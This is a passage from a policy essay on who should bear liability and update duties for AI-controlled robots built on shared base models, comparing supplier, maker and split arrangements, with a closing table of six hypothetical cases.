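The FCC therefore issued a waiver the same day. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029, including updates that keep a robot working, such as security patches. Corrected weights that stop a robot from hitting people would very probably qualify, though an update that only taught the robot to fold laundry is less certain to qualify. These rules would not stop an American supplier from sending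 a fix to a Chinese robot maker, or the maker from installing it on approved robots in the United States.

The waiver doesn't cover hardware, so if the best remedy for the distance error were a second depth camera, the maker would need separate permission to add it. The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* reports that the FCC granted the first such permission for an approved robot in October 2026, and that its permanent rules for changing listed equipment were still pending.

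Makers that want to sell new foreign-produced models must apply to the Department of War by 1 January 2028. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* says applicants must state where the software comes from and who is responsible for updating it. They also need a plan for moving production to the United States, a move that many small robot makers could not afford.

Chan reports that the United States is considering controls on the use of Chinese open-source AI models. If those controls covered robot models, an American robot maker that had retrained a Chinese base model might lose access to its supplier's fixes while its robots were still in use.

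If the FCC let its waiver lapse in January 2029, a foreign-made robot bought in the United States in December 2026 would lose access to security updates after about two years, though its owner could legally keep using it.

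## Where liability and update duties should sit

Current law gives the robot maker most of the responsibility for a robot's safety. But the maker often can't correct the base model, and the supplier can but doesn't promise to. Lawmakers could move the main responsibility to the supplier, leave it with the maker, or split it between them. In each case, they would have to decide who compensates an injured person and who repairs the robots still in use. These may be different companies, because a firm that can afford to pay compensation may not have access to the faulty weights.

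When several companies have shaped a robot, each can blame the others. *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) describes a robotic arm in a German car plant that misidentified a component's orientation in 2024 and injured a worker. There seems to be no independent report of the accident. The arm's manufacturer said the arm had met its mechanical specifications, the AI company said its vision model was as accurate as the contract required, and the integrator said it had followed the AI company's configuration guide. The plant operator, the component supplier and the insurer also denied liability. All these defences could be true at once. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can come from the way several companies' technologies interact, and may appear only once someone uses the combined system.

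### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This doesn't mean preventing every accident, since a robot arm that never moved would injure nobody but would be useless. To choose between companies, he proposed placing the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a financial reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

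In 1972, Calabresi and Hirschoff developed this idea into a test for strict liability. They contrasted it with Judge Learned Hand's test, under which a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. A court applying Hand's test has to do this calculation itself. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, it only has to decide which party was best placed to do the calculation and act on it. Their test is easier to apply to robots, because a judge can't readily work out what retraining a VLA would have cost but can find out who had the weights, the test robots and the accident reports.

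Suppose four robot makers use the same base model. The costs below are invented:

| Hazard | Supplier acts alone | Makers act alone | They divide the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model often fails to recognise people in wheelchairs | Can't finish the job, because the robots run retrained copies | $4 million, or $1 million per maker | $1.8 million: $1 million for corrected weights and a test, then $200,000 per maker |
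| One maker's robot moves too fast for its weight | $600,000 to obtain and test the robot | $20,000 to set a lower speed limit | No saving |

The maker is clearly the cheapest cost avoider for the speed hazard. The wheelchair hazard has no single cheapest cost avoider, because the cheapest solution needs work from both companies.

If the law held only the makers liable, they could in theory pay the supplier $1 million for a fix and save $2.2 million between them. But each maker would prefer to let the others pay, since everyone can use the corrected weights once the supplier publishes them. Makers that downloaded the model may not know who else uses it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell for a broader rule that when several parties can each reduce a risk, any party that faces no liability will tend to do too little about it.

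### Making the model supplier responsible

The argument for placing the main duty on the supplier has three premises:

1. The supplier knows most about faults that many robots share, because it has the training data, its own test results and reports from different makers.
2. It can correct the base model once for everyone.
3. It can bear the cost of injuries better than a small robot maker can.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, sets out the most detailed version of this position in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states. The bill treats the developer of a powerful general model as the manufacturer of a product. The developer can escape this role only by proving that someone else changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning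 doesn't count as such a change, and neither does any modification that the developer should have known its release would make possible.

The bill would also void contracts that require other companies to indemnify the developer, so NVIDIA couldn't use the indemnity in its licences to pass claims under the act on to a robot maker. Distributors and deployers would be jointly liable if their conduct helped cause the harm, and a company that fine-tunes a model for resale counts as a distributor. A start-up that sold robots with a retrained model could therefore have to pay the full compensation and then try to recover part of it from the supplier. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) summary of the bill differs from the text on this point, stating that liability falls only on the developers of these powerful models, not on start-ups.

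The bill would cover a robot model only if it can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and could cause death or serious injury without human control. A planner such as ER 2 would probably qualify, but the supplier of a VLA could argue that producing movements isn't a second area of thinking.

A supplier can repair a planner for everyone when it runs on the supplier's own servers, but is much less able to repair published weights, which it can't update remotely. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider requiring suppliers to monitor how other companies modify a model and to revoke access if a modification is dangerous. They conclude that many such duties would be "impractical for open models".

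Suppliers also know less about the robots than the argument assumes. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. That point is often only one or two steps away. They studied AI services that run on a provider's servers, where the provider at least knows its direct customers. A supplier that lets anyone download its weights may not even know who downloaded them.

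Suppliers could partly compensate with what Williams and colleagues call "buffers", extra safety margins for changes that others are likely to make. No buffer would cover every gripper or kind of robot, but a supplier could, for instance, test its VLA on heavier arms than it expects customers to use and publish the range of masses and speeds it tested. A maker could then check whether its robot was within that range.

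The supplier has more influence over safety lost in fine-tuning. If NVIDIA added refusal examples like those in *HazardArena* to its fine-tuning script for GR00T, every maker that followed the script could benefit. Otherwise, each maker would have to discover the problem and create its own examples. This is a good reason to hold a supplier partly responsible when its recommended method makes a robot less safe, but it doesn't apply if the maker ignores that method.

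Heavy liability could also make suppliers less willing to look for faults. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A supplier that tested whether ordinary fine-tuning made its VLA dangerous might create evidence that future claimants could use against it. Ramakrishnan therefore considers liability inadequate on its own and wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' safety work in advance.

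The assumption that suppliers can afford to pay holds for Google and NVIDIA, but not for a university laboratory or a hobbyist who publishes a retrained model.

### Making the robot maker responsible

The case for the robot maker starts from its position in the middle of the chain:

1. The maker sees the whole machine, including its mass, controller and sensors.
2. It chose the model, retrained it and decided that the robot was ready to sell.
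3. It can include the cost of accidents and insurance in the robot's price.

EU law largely follows this approach, as do the rules that make carmakers responsible for their suppliers' parts. An article from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, goes further and proposes that carmakers pay for accidents involving any car on public roads, including cars with human drivers, because carmakers are in the best position to reduce and insure the costs.

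Another Cato Institute article applies the cheapest-cost-avoider argument to AI models used in finance. It argues that a securities firm using a general model is more likely than the model's developer to be able to prevent violations of securities law, partly because the firm has a compliance department. The same reasoning suits a robot whose danger comes from its speed or task, but not a vision fault that the manufacturer could find only by testing for it.

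Making a manufacturer responsible for the whole robot doesn't enable it to diagnose problems in the model's weights. Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of the EU's AI Act for this reason. Under that draft, a company that used an AI service for a new purpose could have become responsible for how someone else had trained and tested the model. They argued that such a company couldn't comply but would have an incentive to pretend it could.

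A maker can still run behavioural tests, lower the robot's speed or stop selling it. It could also switch to a supplier that provides better fixes, which would put commercial pressure on the others. This works only if there are enough suppliers, and the maker would have to repeat the fine-tuning and tests after switching.

Rules that apply only to makers could weaken safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which one company develops a general AI system, a specialist adapts it and the two share the revenue. Weak safety standards for the specialist alone could make the final product less safe than no standards. An essay from Fast Company Middle East gives the example of food safety, where large suppliers might relax their own controls if only restaurants had to inspect ingredients, because the suppliers would expect the restaurants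 to catch any problems. In the mathematical model, suitable standards for both companies gave better results than regulating one or neither. The result is theoretical, and nobody has measured the effect among robot makers.

Small companies can't absorb the cost of large injury claims. Suppose a maker with $500,000 in assets learns of a fault that has a 10% chance of causing $2 million in injuries. The expected harm is $200,000, so a $100,000 fix is worthwhile. But the maker can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $50,000, and it will skip the fix if it considers only money.

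Compulsory insurance could correct this if the insurer charged more for robots with known, unfixed faults. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends mandatory insurance for certain AI applications and strict liability for some kinds of harm. The policy would have to cover the model's decisions. In Shaik's example, the insurer refused to pay because its policy excluded "autonomous decision-making errors".

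Another option is to require an approved company to take responsibility for a robot before anyone can use it. *Embodied AI* (2025) asks whether the original manufacturer should still be liable when a new model runs on existing hardware, and recommends that governments consider the UK's approach to self-driving cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, an "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for how an automated car drives and must have good financial standing. For most robots, the maker would take this role. A company that replaced the model in robots already sold could apply to take over the role, so an injured person would always know whom to claim from.

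### Splitting the duties

Under a split, each company does the work that it can do best. No published proposal seems to combine all the parts for robots, but a workable version could look like this:

1. The supplier warns every registered robot maker as soon as it confirms a dangerous fault.
2. It provides corrected weights or another remedy, together with a test that reproduces the fault.
3. The maker adapts the fix and passes the test on its own robot within a deadline, such as 120 days. If it can't, it restricts the robots or switches them off.
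4. Insurance compensates injured people, and an industry fund takes over if the maker has failed.

The test is the most useful part for makers that can't interpret weights. They can test a robot by placing a wheelchair in front of it 300 times, even if they don't know why the model overlooks wheelchairs. But some makers might train their models on the supplied scenes without fixing the wider problem, so the supplier should provide a method for generating new scenes rather than a fixed set.

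Williams and colleagues also favour duties for both suppliers and the companies that modify their models, but would introduce them in stages. Governments would start with voluntary guidance for both. When regulating suppliers, governments would require them to consider likely modifications. They would regulate the modifying companies only if monitoring showed it was necessary.

Their possible rule for these companies would apply only if the original model was already regulated. The company must also have knowingly and significantly weakened a safeguard, or had another reason to believe that its change created an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register and show that the modified model was safe enough. This would suit someone who deliberately removes a chatbot's refusals, but a robot maker might not know that its harmless demonstrations had made a VLA more dangerous. For robots, the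 duty to test should depend on the modification itself, such as new weights or a heavier arm, not on what the maker knew.

Williams and colleagues explain that aviation already requires a company making a major change to a certified aircraft to show that the change is safe in combination with the original design. They also describe EU food rules that require each business to know who supplied a product and which business received it. With similar records for robots, a supplier could warn the makers, who would pass the warning on to integrators and owners, without any company needing to see the whole chain.

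A fund would matter most after a bankruptcy. If it cost $500,000 to adapt a fix for a failed maker's 1,000 robots, a levy of $50 on each of 10,000 robots would cover the work. The fund would also need the retrained weights and the key for signing updates, so makers would have to deposit copies with a trustee while they were still in business. A flat levy would make careful makers pay for careless ones. The fund could reduce this unfairness by charging more to makers that are slow to patch their robots.

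The fund could also compensate people when nobody can establish which company caused an injury. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) cites the US vaccine compensation fund, where about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. For cases in court, the paper proposes a rule based on the US law for cleaning up polluted sites. Each company in the chain would owe a share of the compensation unless it could show otherwise.

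The main objection to splitting the duties is that it gives companies more to argue about. A maker could blame the supplier for a late or useless fix, and the supplier could blame the maker's training data. To keep that dispute from delaying compensation, the injured person could claim the full amount from the maker or its insurer, which could then recover a share from the supplier. Licence terms that block this recovery would have to be unenforceable, or the supplier would have little reason to meet its own duties.

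Suppliers might also delay warnings because a warning could be used as evidence against them. US federal courts already bar safety measures taken after an injury as proof that a product was defective. Lawmakers could give similar protection to warnings issued promptly, while still letting the injured person prove the defect in other ways.

### The records each party would have to keep

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms from AI are often hard to trace to specific design choices. The companies could settle many disputes by rerunning the base model and the modified one on the same scene, but only if they have kept both.

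| Who | What to keep | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Every released version, its safety tests, fault reports, and the dates of warnings and fixes | Whether the fault was in the base model, and when the supplier knew |
| Robot maker | Every version sold, the training data, tests before and after each change, and the robot's mass and speed limits | Whether the retraining or the body caused the injury |
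| Integrator or owner | Changes to tools, loads, layout and software, and any updates they refused | Whether a later change caused the injury |
| The robot itself | Camera images, instructions, model outputs and motor commands from just before an accident | Which part of the system failed |

Keeping old models takes little storage. GR00T N1.7 has about three billion weights, or about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so 20 versions would fit on an ordinary laptop. Recordings from a home robot are more sensitive because they may capture children or private conversations. The robot could continuously overwrite them and save only the last minute before a collision or emergency stop.

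The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep safety records for six years. If a developer failed to produce them, a court could assume that the missing records counted against it. Six years would be too short in the EU, where claims can be brought for up to ten. The bill also doesn't require companies that retrain models to keep these records, although theirs could be decisive.

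*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system, so that courts can assign liability to the company that controls the failed layer. For robots, this register would help after a company replaced the planner or took over a bankrupt maker's updates. It would be less useful when the failure came from the combination of two layers, such as a sound VLA in a body too heavy for its speed.

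### The costs of central control

A supplier that is liable for every robot built on its model will want to control what other companies do with that model. It might forbid fine-tuning, or approve only robots that use its own hardware. Williams and colleagues warn that duties on suppliers could encourage them to be too restrictive and could strengthen their market power. A regulator should be as sceptical of such restrictions as the EU courts were of Google's, and ask the supplier to show that each one prevents a particular hazard.

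Companies that control an AI service don't always take responsibility for it. Cobbe and colleagues describe how AI service providers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming liability for what happens when customers use it. A supplier that can replace a robot's planner overnight should therefore have to let robot makers test the new version first and take responsibility for any faults it introduces.

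A central supplier is also a single point of failure, as CrowdStrike was. A shared fault in a robot model could injure people in many places before anyone recognised the pattern. Insurers can predict the total cost of thousands of unrelated accidents fairly well, but one fault in a popular model could lead to claims against many makers in the same month. Insurers may therefore exclude such faults from their policies, in which case the industry fund would need a government guarantee.

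Regulators would have trouble judging the size of this danger. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the evidence on relationships between AI companies underdeveloped. Counting the robots that depend on each base model would be a good start.

Suppliers might also stop publishing their weights. NVIDIA can recover some of its costs by selling computers for robots, but a university that gives a model away has no such income. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply to any harm that occurred after it took effect, even if the developer had released the model years earlier. A developer therefore couldn't end its liability for copies already in use by withdrawing the model, and its safest choice would be not to publish the next one.

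If suppliers kept all their models private, safety research would suffer too. The fine-tuning experiments by Chang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues depended on access to the weights, and outsiders would need the suppliers' permission to run such experiments.

A lighter duty for free models would avoid much of this damage. The supplier would have to warn users about dangerous faults it knows of, publish its tests and state how long it will provide fixes. It would owe compensation only for faults present at release, and a non-profit supplier could be exempt from that too. Companies that earn money from the model, including through hardware sales, would have the full duties. Robot makers could still use unsupported models, but they would need insurance that covered the lack of a supplier.

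### How each position would decide the six cases

The table applies a simple version of each position to the six earlier cases and shows who would bear the final cost of the visitor's injury. Under the split, the visitor could first claim the full amount from the robot maker or its insurer. If the responsible maker had gone out of business, the fund would pay.

| Case | Supplier responsible | Robot maker responsible | Split duties |
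|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in the untouched base model | Supplier | Robot maker | Supplier |
| A safe behaviour lost in fine-tuning | Supplier, because it could foresee ordinary fine-tuning | Robot maker | Robot maker, with a share for the supplier if the maker followed its recommended method |
| A body the model never suited | Supplier, unless it could not have foreseen such a body | Robot maker | Robot maker, unless the supplier had approved that body and speed |
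| A fix that the maker never shipped | Supplier, because the fault was in its model | Robot maker | Supplier until the deadline, then the robot maker |
| A fix that causes the injury | Supplier, if it wrote the fix | Robot maker | Supplier for a faulty fix, and the robot maker if it skipped the tests on its own robot |
| An owner who installs another model | Supplier of the new model | The owner, who takes the maker's place | The owner, with a share for the new supplier if its model was faulty |
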